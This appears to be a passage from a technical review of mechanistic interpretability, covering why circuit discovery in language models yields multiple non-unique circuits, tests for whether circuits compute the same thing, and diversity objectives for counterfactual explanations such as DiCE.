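A language model has too many circuits to list, but Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons from the two-step riddles. Copying values from the simpler question into all 12 makes the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz copied the values into each subset and recorded whether the preference flipped.

| Model | Riddles that the whole group flips | Size of the smallest flipping subset: median (range) | Of these riddles, those with two flipping subsets that share no neuron |
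|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 (1 to 6) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 2 (1 to 8) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 2 (1 to 7) | 7 of 8 |

Most of the group was therefore unnecessary. In 17 of the 28 riddles, two completely separate subsets could each change the answer. A researcher who found only one could easily have called it the circuit for that riddle.

The reason is probably closer to P + Q than to max(P, Q). A scaled sum of the single neurons' effects accounted for 84 to 90 percent of the variation between subsets, depending on the model. Suppose the model scores "Scar" 2.5 higher than the other answer, and each of the 12 neurons can reduce this gap by 1. Then any three neurons flip the answer, which gives 220 minimal flipping subsets, and up to four of these can be chosen with no neurons in common. If the gap is 6.5 instead, a flip takes seven neurons, and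 any two groups of seven must share at least two.

Yavuz's results fit this arithmetic. Separate flipping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 riddles where the model's margin was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the first model's results, and so calls the finding exploratory.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a similar but general proof that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with the size of a model that many of them must produce almost the same output, which is close enough for faithfulness if the model has some margin.

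Yavuz's experiment is narrower than that, covering only 12 neurons per riddle, which Yavuz picked for their strong individual effects, so it can't rule out other groups elsewhere in the model. Yavuz identified the separate subsets by comparing logits, without checking what text the model would then write. A flip also shows only that a subset is enough to change the answer, not that the subset would pass a test of faithfulness.

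### Why the smallest circuit need not be unique

One natural remedy is to accept only minimal circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings of "minimal" using a toy network that takes inputs x₁ and x₂ and XORs the outputs of six components. Component v₁ outputs x₂, v₂ and v₃ both output x₁, v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ always outputs 0. Equal values cancel under XOR, so the network outputs x₂.

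| Type of minimal circuit | What it requires, besides faithfulness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose removal breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} shows why testing one part at a time isn't enough to find unnecessary parts. Removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit, but it still works without both because they only cancelled each other. The circuit {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal, meaning that removing any of its parts breaks it, yet it is twice as big as {v₁}. Replacing v₂ with v₃, v₄ with v₅, or both works equally well, so this network has five subset-minimal circuits: {v₁}, {v₂, v₄}, {v₃, v₄}, {v₂, v₅} and {v₃, v₅}.

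Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts settles this example, because no other circuit is as small as {v₁}. It doesn't settle max(P, Q), where the circuits {P} and {Q} each have one part. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves that no general preference for simplicity can break such a tie. Swapping P and Q leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats them alike must rank the two circuits equally. Even when one circuit is the smallest, it may be smaller by only one node, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* asks whether that is reason enough to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

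Hadad and colleagues also study blocking sets, which are groups of parts such that any circuit that leaves out the whole group is unfaithful. In max(P, Q), P and Q together form a blocking set, but neither does alone. Assuming that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, Hadad and colleagues prove that a smallest faithful circuit is a smallest set that contains at least one member of every blocking set.

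The ambiguity comes from blocking sets of two or more parts in which no part blocks alone, because the researcher can choose which of those parts to include in the circuit. A part that blocks by itself belongs to every faithful circuit, and removing parts one at a time will find it. Under the same assumption, a network has exactly one subset-minimal circuit only if every blocking set contains a part that blocks by itself.

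The assumption often fails. In the XOR example, {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} isn't. The assumption probably fails in GPT-2 small too, where some heads lower the logit difference. Hadad and colleagues show that it is guaranteed to hold if a circuit must stay faithful over a wide enough range of inputs and replacement values. Using such a test on small image classifiers, they searched for blocking sets of up to three parts, and in some runs they found a circuit that was provably the smallest. They didn't count how many other circuits of the same size would have passed the test.

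### Variation that more data would remove

Two runs of a discovery method can also give different circuits because the method's measurements are imprecise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary for reasons like this. They used three tasks (IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement) and three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version). They sampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new data sets and repeated the whole search on each. In other runs they used fresh or paraphrased prompts.

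| Change to the prompts | Average edge overlap between circuits | Share of prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| Fresh prompts of the same general kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.561 is low for what is meant to be the same search. But a circuit that disagrees with the model on 44 percent of prompts isn't a good explanation. The same contrast has multiple explanations only if several circuits all work, and these figures mostly describe circuits that don't work well.

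Part of the variation arises before anyone selects a circuit. Méloux and colleagues patched every edge in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the average effect. With a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Using more prompts would make the averages more reliable, but it wouldn't remove the differences between prompts or any systematic error in the approximation.

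Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, which means that even unlimited data would not single out one circuit. They say the instability they found is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between circuits sometimes formed distinct clusters, which could happen if the runs were switching between a few different circuits or if a few edges were close to the threshold for inclusion.

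Noise and true multiplicity can also occur together. P and Q are equally good candidates for the circuit, so random variation in the sample would decide which one a method keeps, even with more data. A better check is to score both circuits on a large fresh sample under the same contrast. If one fails, the disagreement was noise, and if both pass, both are valid circuits for that contrast.

One result in the study comes fairly close to this. On the greater-than task, five variants of the method, all using the same type of patching, produced circuits of 10 to 23 edges for the instruction-trained Llama model. Each circuit disagreed with the model on 20 percent of prompts, but their overlap with a common reference circuit ranged from 0.09 to 0.57.

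Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts using the same software would report the same explanation. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of reasonable settings for the IOI task on GPT-2 small. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement by a fixed rule. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many parts in the early layers, and the next most common to a few parts in the late layers.

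Random sampling of prompts contributed almost nothing to the disagreement. Comparing only analyses that used the same random seed, which determined the prompts, lowered the rate of disagreement by less than 0.1 percentage points. Comparing only those with the same replacement method lowered it by 3 points, and only those with the same corrupted prompts by 2. So neither noise nor the choice of contrast seems to account for most of the disagreement. But fixing one setting can't reduce disagreement much while the others still vary. The analyses also differed in how they measured faithfulness and how much of it they required, so some would have rejected circuits that others accepted. The result therefore doesn't establish that thousands of circuits are all correct.

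### Whether a stricter test would leave one circuit

Some researchers would answer that several circuits pass only because the test is too easy. In max(P, Q), the experimenter could run the corrupted input and force P to 1. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit {Q}, which ignores P, predicts 0. Forcing Q to 1 rules out {P} in the same way, so only {P, Q} is left. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves the same result for an equivalent network. It also proves that if at least one explanation answers every question exactly, adding more questions never increases the number of explanations that do.

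Testing a wider range of inputs can also help. If P is 1 and Q is 0 on another input, and the reverse is true on a third, then {P} fails on one of these and {Q} on the other. Hadad and colleagues chose circuits for image classifiers by checking a sample of inputs, and found that only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of the circuits stayed faithful under every small change to those inputs. Their own method guarantees this faithfulness for every circuit it returns, and its circuits were only slightly larger.

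Chen and colleagues measure a circuit's completeness by how badly the model does after the whole circuit is removed. Requiring completeness instead of faithfulness moves the ambiguity from the OR gates to the AND gates, because the smallest complete circuit needs every edge into the OR gates but only one into each AND gate. A circuit that must be both faithful and complete needs all the edges, which leaves only one possible circuit in their idealised setting.

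However, someone would still have to show that this reply works in a trained network. In the tiny XOR network, 159 placements passed even a fairly strict test, in which researchers copied values between runs and checked the effect. It is obvious which components to force in max(P, Q), but the redundant pathways in a large model may differ from one prompt to the next. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes finding the right interventions as an open problem.

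Stricter requirements can also make a circuit too large to be useful. In the example, the circuit that survives is {P, Q}, which is the whole network. Each further question can force the circuit to include more parts, until it is as large and unhelpful as the union over every possible contrast. New inputs also usually introduce new contrasts. If only one circuit survives them, it answers a broader question, and the original question still has several answers.

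Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe the underlying problem as "validation is not identification". A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit passes the test, but not whether a rival would pass too. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section on the assumptions under which its evidence would single out one explanation. Defenders of stricter tests would need to choose the test in advance, look for rivals as hard as they looked for the circuit, and report that none passed.

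### Whether explanation needs one circuit

Others reply that explanations need not be unique. Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives this example and acknowledges that, on a pragmatic view, explanations only need to help people predict or control a model.

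*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats some non-uniqueness as unavoidable, because the same circuit can be described coarsely or in detail, and the circuit itself counts as a trivial description of its own behaviour. The paper therefore studies when two interpretations are equivalent instead of looking for a single right one. This approach works well for descriptions at different levels of detail, but less well for {P} and {Q}, which are at the same level and name different parts.

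The pragmatic reply works only if the rival circuits agree on whatever people want to use them for. {P} and {Q} predict the output on the original input equally well. But someone who reads that P is the circuit for the behaviour, and disables P to remove it, will find that nothing changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a similar warning that explanations that fit the existing data equally well can make widely different predictions on new data. Transfer tests, which try a circuit on inputs or contrasts other than those used to find it, can detect some of these disagreements.

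Researchers who accept this reply would also have to stop writing that they discovered or uncovered "the circuit" for a task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* lists papers that do this, including the original IOI study. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, which for max(P, Q) means saying that either component is enough. That statement is short, true and more useful than naming one component. But the widest of the tiny networks had a median of 910,000 interpretations, and a complete list of that length would be useless unless someone could say what its entries have in common.

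## Testing whether different circuits compute the same thing

Edge overlap can mislead researchers about whether two circuits compute the same thing. A search can keep either of two redundant connections, so circuits with few common edges may carry out the same computation. Circuits may also share many edges and compute different things, because one connection can transmit different information on different prompts. Researchers have to run the circuits to find out whether their computations match.

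### Four tests

A transfer test measures how well a circuit found under one condition performs on the inputs or contrasts of another. If it performs as well there as the circuit found under that other condition, the structural differences between the two circuits did not affect the output.

Circuits that use different mechanisms can still pass. In the max(P, Q) network, {P} and {Q} both pass on every input where P and Q agree. A shared-core test catches this case by scoring only the edges that the circuits share. {P} and {Q} share none, so the score is 0. If the shared edges do nearly as well as either whole circuit, the circuits differ only in edges that hardly matter.

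An interchange test patches the full model rather than the circuits, replacing its internal state on one prompt with the state from a prompt in the other condition. If the model then gives the second prompt's answer, the later layers can use both states in the same way.

Each of these tests may find no difference simply because it is too weak to detect one. To guard against that, the researcher runs a positive control by applying the same tests to a model known to use two mechanisms, where they ought to find a difference.

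### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran all four tests on a copying task. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and it has to continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five words with other random ones. The researchers could change the words without changing the rule the model has to follow.

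They varied the words by how often they occur in The Pile, the text on which the Pythia models trained. Four frequency bands each contained 703 lower-case words, matched for length across bands, and a control condition drew on all four bands in proportion to how often each word occurs. They ran the ACDC search on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three times per condition with fresh words, which gave 75 circuits. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, every circuit kept at least 80 percent of the model's accuracy. All 75 circuits outperformed 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and removing a circuit left the model with at most one right answer in 225.

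| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

The circuits lose only one to three points of accuracy on average when tested on other conditions, even though their structure could suggest that the models process rare and common words differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialisation. Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands in all five models, but the difference is tiny next to the variation between repeated searches in a single band. The rare-word circuits were bigger in the four larger models, and in the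 largest model only 15 percent of the edges that any search selected turned up in every condition.

One failure is larger than the averages show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1 percent on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7 percent on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the larger rare-word circuits contain most of the edges in the common-word ones. This is probably right, and it suggests that rare words need more of the same machinery, but the common-word circuits in this model still leave out something that rare words need.

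How much of the circuit's accuracy the shared core recovers depends on how strictly the core is defined. Edges found in all five conditions recovered 71 percent of the accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 percent in the largest. When the researchers also included edges found in three or four of the five conditions, the core closed at least 99 percent of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The strict core contains the known copying mechanism, in which some heads attend to the previous word and induction heads use that information to find what came next. In Pythia-1B, it includes every head the researchers labelled an induction head.

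The interchange test copies the state at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. Models with more than 70 million parameters then gave the source prompt's answer at least 94 percent of the time, and the rate for pairs from different bands was within 0.4 points of the rate for pairs from the same band. Copying at the first three layers never changed the answer, so the test can fail. However, it worked best late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the state probably already encodes the answer. A successful swap therefore shows that the model stores rare and common answers in the same way, but shows less about how it found them.

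One difference was that the models settled on the right answer later for rare words, at 78 to 90 percent of the way through the layers, compared with 61 to 72 percent for common words. The whole models and the extracted circuits both showed this delay.

A smaller study of subject-verb agreement had similar results. Circuits transferred well between nouns of different frequency, and the edges found in at least three of five conditions recovered nearly all of a circuit's accuracy. The circuits for rare words weren't consistently larger this time, and in four of the five models, circuits transferred better from common to rare words than from rare to common. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not repeat the interchange test on this task.

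### What the tests could have missed

For the positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the query and answers with the token that followed it. Under the other, it ignores the rest of the prompt and answers from a fixed table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. Before any circuit search, the researchers disabled groups of components and found that in six of the seven, copying depended on the attention heads after the first layer and table lookup depended on the MLP blocks.

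The tests found the difference in all six of those models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected by chance for circuits of those sizes, and the parts specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms that use almost entirely different kinds of component. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the control doesn't show the tests would detect a subtler division in a model that nobody designed to have one.

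The copying experiment could reliably detect an own-band advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. All five models showed a statistically significant advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues regard it as a side effect of using replacement values from other prompts, because it nearly vanished with zeros and was not significant with averages. These two results don't strongly support that explanation. With zeros, the larger models' circuits hardly worked at all, so they could show little advantage. With averages, the advantage in the three largest models was about five to seven points, two to four times as large as with values from other prompts, but the results were too variable for it to reach significance. A small real specialisation remains possible.

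The search also kept or removed each edge at all prompt positions at once. If rare and common words use the same edge at different positions, a transferred circuit includes that edge at both positions, and the test shows no difference.

### Keeping an edge or keeping everything a component sends

The result of a transfer test also depends on what "keeping the circuit" means. Suppose a head sends its output to three later components, and the search selects only one of those connections. An edge-level evaluation keeps that connection and replaces the other two. A source-level evaluation is more lenient: it keeps all three, because the head is the source of at least one selected edge.

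Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference on the strict shared core. The source-level score was 22 points higher in Pythia-70M and 85 points higher in Pythia-1.4B, where a core that got about 12 percent of the answers right by itself appeared to get about 97 percent. This gap is for the core, and complete circuits have less to gain, but it shows that a high source-level score may be weak evidence about the edges in question. If two circuits use mostly the same heads but connect them differently, a source-level test treats them as nearly the same circuit, so transfer is almost guaranteed. Bayat Makou and colleagues write that most circuit studies evaluate at the source level or at the level of whole components.

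### Sentence templates whose circuits hardly overlap

The frequency bands changed the words in the prompt but not its form. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that changing the form can have a much larger effect. They found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts built from many sentence templates. The circuits fell into two groups of templates, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

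They found these circuits with a new scoring method, CEAP, which is a correction to EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the original in *K* small steps and record, at each step *k*, the activation *a* that passes along an edge and the gradient of the metric *M*, which is how fast the output would change if that activation did. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the activation by the average gradient:

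$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a^{K} - a^{0}) \times \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}$$

CEAP multiplies each step's gradient by the change in the activation during that step:

$$\text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,(a^{k+1} - a^{k})$$

CEAP and EAP-IG can rank edges differently. Suppose one activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, while its gradients are 1, 0 and 1. Its real contribution is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is what CEAP calculates. EAP-IG multiplies the total change, 5/3, by the average gradient, 2/3, and gets 10/9, because it counts the large middle step even though that step had no effect. A second activation that rises steadily by 3 with a gradient of 1/3 contributes 1 by either formula. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first activation above the second, although the second changes the output more. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP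 never misranks activations this way when the contributions add up.

To test whether the correction makes circuits more stable, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same pool and repeated the search on each, for four models and three tasks. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and usually more, but they weren't consistently more faithful. They explain that once the edges outside the circuit have replacement values, the activations no longer follow the path the method used for scoring. Better scoring also doesn't produce one circuit for all templates, since CEAP itself found different circuits for different templates. Models trained to have mostly zero weights tend to have smaller circuits and were a possible remedy, but on two coding tasks they also used different circuits for different templates.

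Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. Their circuits overlap heavily within a group and barely at all outside it, which looks more like the two-rule control than like rare and common words. In this respect their evidence is stronger than the evidence from the frequency bands. But they did not test transfer systematically, and report only one pair of prompts, whose circuits had an overlap of 0.126. On "The teachers the parent", the full model favoured the right verb form by a margin of 0.12, and the prompt's own circuit favoured it by 0.07. With the circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and", the margin was −0.22, so the wrong form was favoured. Transfer mostly worked in the other direction, where the senators prompt kept a margin of 0.26 out of 0.35.

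Wu and colleagues describe the negative margin as the borrowed circuit pushing the model toward the wrong verb form, but the margin could also mean that the circuit did nothing. The replacement values come from a corrupted prompt that calls for that form, so the model would prefer it even if the circuit transmitted no useful information. The model's score on the corrupted prompt would distinguish the two explanations, but their table of results for this pair doesn't include it.

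The templates also differ in their contrast. In some, the corrupted prompt changes the first noun, as when "The book from the shelves" becomes "The books from the shelves", and the model has to carry the number past another noun. In others, it changes the last word, as when "parent" becomes "parents" in the teachers prompt, so the number is already where the model needs it. This difference alone could send the information along different edges, so some of the gap between the template groups may come from the choice of contrast.

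Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. If researchers use overlap to judge whether circuits are the same, this definition would needlessly split the copying task into several tasks. It would work better if they used a transfer test instead.

### One head with two incoming signals

Two circuits can also differ within the components they share. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced one circuit per prompt with a method called ACC++, which needs no corrupted prompt. For each attention head that matters to the answer, ACC++ finds which earlier components caused the head to attend where it did by removing their contributions one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. Each contribution, or signal, is a small part of what a component writes, usually a single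 direction in the model's vector space.

On the IOI task, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two distinct groups, depending on whether the recipient's name comes first or second. Pythia-160M's circuits depended more on wording, such as whether the sentence begins with "While" or "Then". In GPT-2 small, name mover head 9.9 does the same job in both groups, but the signals that direct it differ.

In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching signal at "to", so head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". This mechanism can't work for "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", because the recipient, "Justin", comes first. There, head 9.9 relies on more general signals about parallel and repeated structure.

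A language model wrote these descriptions after looking at passages where each signal was strong, and Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive. The difference between the two prompt types doesn't depend on them, because the summed signals reaching head 9.9 from each type point in opposing directions. Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern in a multilingual model, which reused the same components for IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but often with different signals.

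Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether circuits transfer between templates. An ordinary transfer test might not show whether the circuits compute the same thing. If one edge carries the "second item" signal on some prompts and the "parallel structure" signal on others, keeping the edge keeps both signals, and the circuit will transfer. A more informative test would, on one group of prompts, remove only the signals found on the other group. If head 9.9 still copies the right name, the two groups depend on different information.

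### Circuits that any task would share

A circuit can also transfer well because it consists of parts the model needs for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) tested this on six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, it selected the top tenth of the units in every example's circuit and defined the task's circuit as the units that recurred in at least half of the 1,000 examples. It did this once with whole heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with individual neurons.

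| Unit | Share of an example's circuit that recurs across the task | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Whole components recur from example to example but are barely specific to the task, since removing the addition circuit damages another task about as much as removing that task's own circuit does. Neurons are specific to the task but barely recur. The figures are for EAP-IG. A second scoring method gave a gap of 5.4 points for components and 26.8 for neurons, and the conclusions held when removed parts were replaced with averages instead of zeros.

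IOI and addition are exceptions. Removing the IOI neurons left accuracy on IOI unchanged, so that circuit was not specific to any task. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the start of the text. High overlap is therefore as poor a guide as low overlap to whether two circuits compute the same thing. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the circuits that the two scoring methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23.

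Few neurons recur across examples, but the examples may still share a mechanism. In Yavuz's riddles, separate groups of neurons could have the same effect on an answer, and different examples might likewise use interchangeable neurons. Running one example's neuron circuit on another example would show whether they do.

### Running every circuit under every contrast

The following procedure is an inference from the results of these studies, none of which sets it out. A researcher who has found one circuit under each of several contrasts can score every circuit under every contrast and put the scores in a table with a row for each circuit and a column for each contrast. Pomerants and colleagues did this for their four ways of corrupting a protein. The pattern of scores helps show why the circuits differ.

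| Scores of circuits A and B | Example | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both work under both contrasts | {P} and {Q} in the max(P, Q) network | The circuits are interchangeable for these questions. The score of their common edges shows whether they are one mechanism or two redundant ones. |
| A works under both, B only under its own | {D, W} and {W} in the toy IOI network, with three different names and the swapped prompt | A's contrast removes more information, so its circuit has to supply more. |
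| Each works only under its own | The copying rule and the memorised table | The circuits rely on different parts, because the mechanisms or the questions differ. |

When two circuits fail on each other's prompts, the model may use different mechanisms for the two sets of prompts, or the circuits may differ only because the prompts were corrupted differently. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher can search again using the same corruption scheme for both sets. If the new circuits still fail on each other's prompts, the model probably uses different mechanisms. For Wu and colleagues' templates, this would mean comparing only templates whose corrupted prompts change the same noun in the same place.

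The table needs reference points. Repeated searches under the same contrast show how much scores vary between runs, and random circuits of the same size show what a circuit could score by chance. Replacing every component gives the score of an empty circuit, which would have resolved the case of the teachers prompt. A column for an unrelated task shows whether a circuit works on every task because it contains general-purpose components. All scores should be computed at the edge level, because otherwise connections that the search rejected will contribute to them.

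Wu and colleagues also give a reason to divide the circuit's average by the model's average instead of averaging the percentages for each prompt. Individual prompts mostly get extreme faithfulness scores when the model scores the competing answers almost equally, which makes the denominator close to zero.

Finding the 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours of computation on GPUs, but scoring a finished circuit on another condition's prompts takes a small fraction of the time needed to find it. For the two IOI name orders, the smallest useful test would run each order's circuit on its own prompts and on the other's, giving a table of four scores. Franco and colleagues' result concerns signals, so a second table would repeat the test with signals in place of edges.

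## Asking for diverse explanations and diverse circuits

Researchers found most of the rival circuits described so far when they changed the prompts or reran a search. Programs can also look for different answers on purpose. Researchers first built them for counterfactual explanations, and one group has since done the same for circuits.

### Rewarding distance between counterfactuals

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE to return several counterfactuals at once. Its original version doesn't search randomly. It chooses a whole set of *k* counterfactuals for an input *x* by minimising

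$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{yloss}(f(c_i),y)\;+\;\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(c_i,x)\;-\;\lambda_2\det(K),\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\text{dist}(c_i,c_j)}$$

The first term is for validity. It falls to zero once the model favours the wanted outcome *y* by a fixed margin, so the search gains nothing by pushing a counterfactual further than that. The second term is the average distance from the original input. The third uses a table *K* of how similar the counterfactuals are to each other, with 1 for an identical pair and values near 0 for a distant one. The determinant of this table grows as the counterfactuals move apart. For two counterfactuals at distance *d* it is

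$$\det(K) = 1 - \frac{1}{(1+d)^2}$$

which gives 0 for *d* = 0, 0.75 for *d* = 1 and 0.94 for *d* = 3. Most of the reward comes from making the two answers differ at all.

With three or more counterfactuals, the determinant is 0 if any two are identical, however far away the others are, but the average distance can still be large. For example, two identical counterfactuals and a third at distance 3 from them have an average distance of 2, the same as three counterfactuals that are all 2 apart. The determinant is 0 for the first set and 0.74 for the second.

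In the loan example, an applicant could have succeeded with an income of 60 instead of 40, savings of 15 instead of 5, or no debt and savings of 10. Mothilal and colleagues measure distance by dividing each change by the feature's typical spread and averaging over the features. The table's totals, where lower is better, use that distance and their weights, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, and leave out the validity term.

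| Two explanations offered | Average distance from the applicant | Distance between them | Determinant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 60, twice | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Income 60; savings 15 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| Savings 15; no debt and savings 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 | −0.31 |
| Income 60; income 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 | −0.31 |

The formula picks a sensible pair from this list, income and savings. But it rates the last two pairs equally, although "earn 60 or earn 100" gives the applicant only one thing to do.

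Someone also has to choose the weights, and nothing about the applicant makes one choice right. Mothilal and colleagues tried a grid of values and compared how diverse and how close the results were. With two counterfactuals a distance *d* apart, moving one a little further from both the applicant and the other counterfactual increases the distance penalty by λ₁/2 per unit of distance and the diversity reward by 2λ₂/(1 + *d*)³. At the weights Mothilal and colleagues used, the two rates are equal when *d* = 1. If λ₂ is doubled, they are equal at about *d* = 1.5, and if it is halved, at about *d* = 0.6.

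On 500 cases from each of four data sets, DiCE almost always found as many valid and distinct counterfactuals as the researchers asked for, up to ten. Methods that don't reward diversity returned more duplicates and failures as more were requested. However, DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original input than those of methods that only minimise change. Mothilal and colleagues call this trade-off between diversity and closeness inherent.

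Diverse counterfactuals can also be unrealistic. For a single 22-year-old woman with a service job and a high school education, DiCE offered four ways to be classified as earning over $50,000. One made her a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree. Another made her 12 years older and self-employed, with a doctorate. The most practical one required professional school, a 57-hour week and marriage. Mothilal and colleagues attribute the changes in marital status to correlations in the data and suggest filtering out changes that break known causal rules.

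### What counts as different

Two later methods keep the determinant but change the distance inside it. *GradCFA* (2026) uses the sum of absolute differences, and *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) uses straight-line distance. *DCFO* (2025), which explains why a data point counts as an outlier, divides the possible inputs into regions and accepts at most one counterfactual from each, instead of using distance to test diversity. It does this because many almost identical counterfactuals explain no more than one.

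Laugel and colleagues sort the definitions into three groups. Diversity in feature values means the counterfactuals lie far apart, as in DiCE. Diversity in actions means they involve different actions by the person, such as changing different features or moving the same feature in opposite directions. Diversity in criteria means each counterfactual strikes a different balance between goals such as small changes and few changes. Of the 33 methods in their table, 24 belong to the first group, six to the second and four to the third (one method belongs to two groups).

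Laugel and colleagues think the field has mostly chosen the wrong kind of diversity. The usual argument for offering several explanations is that nobody knows what the person needs, so the person should choose. That only works if the person can see how the options differ. People can see this when the options involve different actions, or when they differ on criteria a layperson can recognise, such as the number of changes, but not when they differ on technical criteria, such as how densely the data cluster around the counterfactual. Distance between feature values is only a proxy for different actions, and the two incomes in the loan table show how that proxy can fail. Laugel and colleagues make an exception for engineers debugging a model, since scattered counterfactuals can show them where its decision boundary runs.

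### More to read

Tompkins, Singh and Miller, in *The Effect of Diversity in Counterfactual Machine Learning Explanations*, tested whether extra explanations are worth the effort of reading them. They recruited people online and kept 208 who gave sensible answers. Participants studied eight credit applications with a model's decisions and zero, one, two, four or eight counterfactuals for each, then predicted the model's decisions on eight new applications. Two counterfactuals helped more than four or eight, and people who had received many said they would have preferred fewer. Whether the counterfactuals changed the same features or different ones made no difference to understanding or trust.

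That last result is weaker than it sounds. Each of the eight groups had only 20 to 39 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The "low diversity" sets were also fairly diverse, because up to two-thirds of the features they changed could appear in only one counterfactual.

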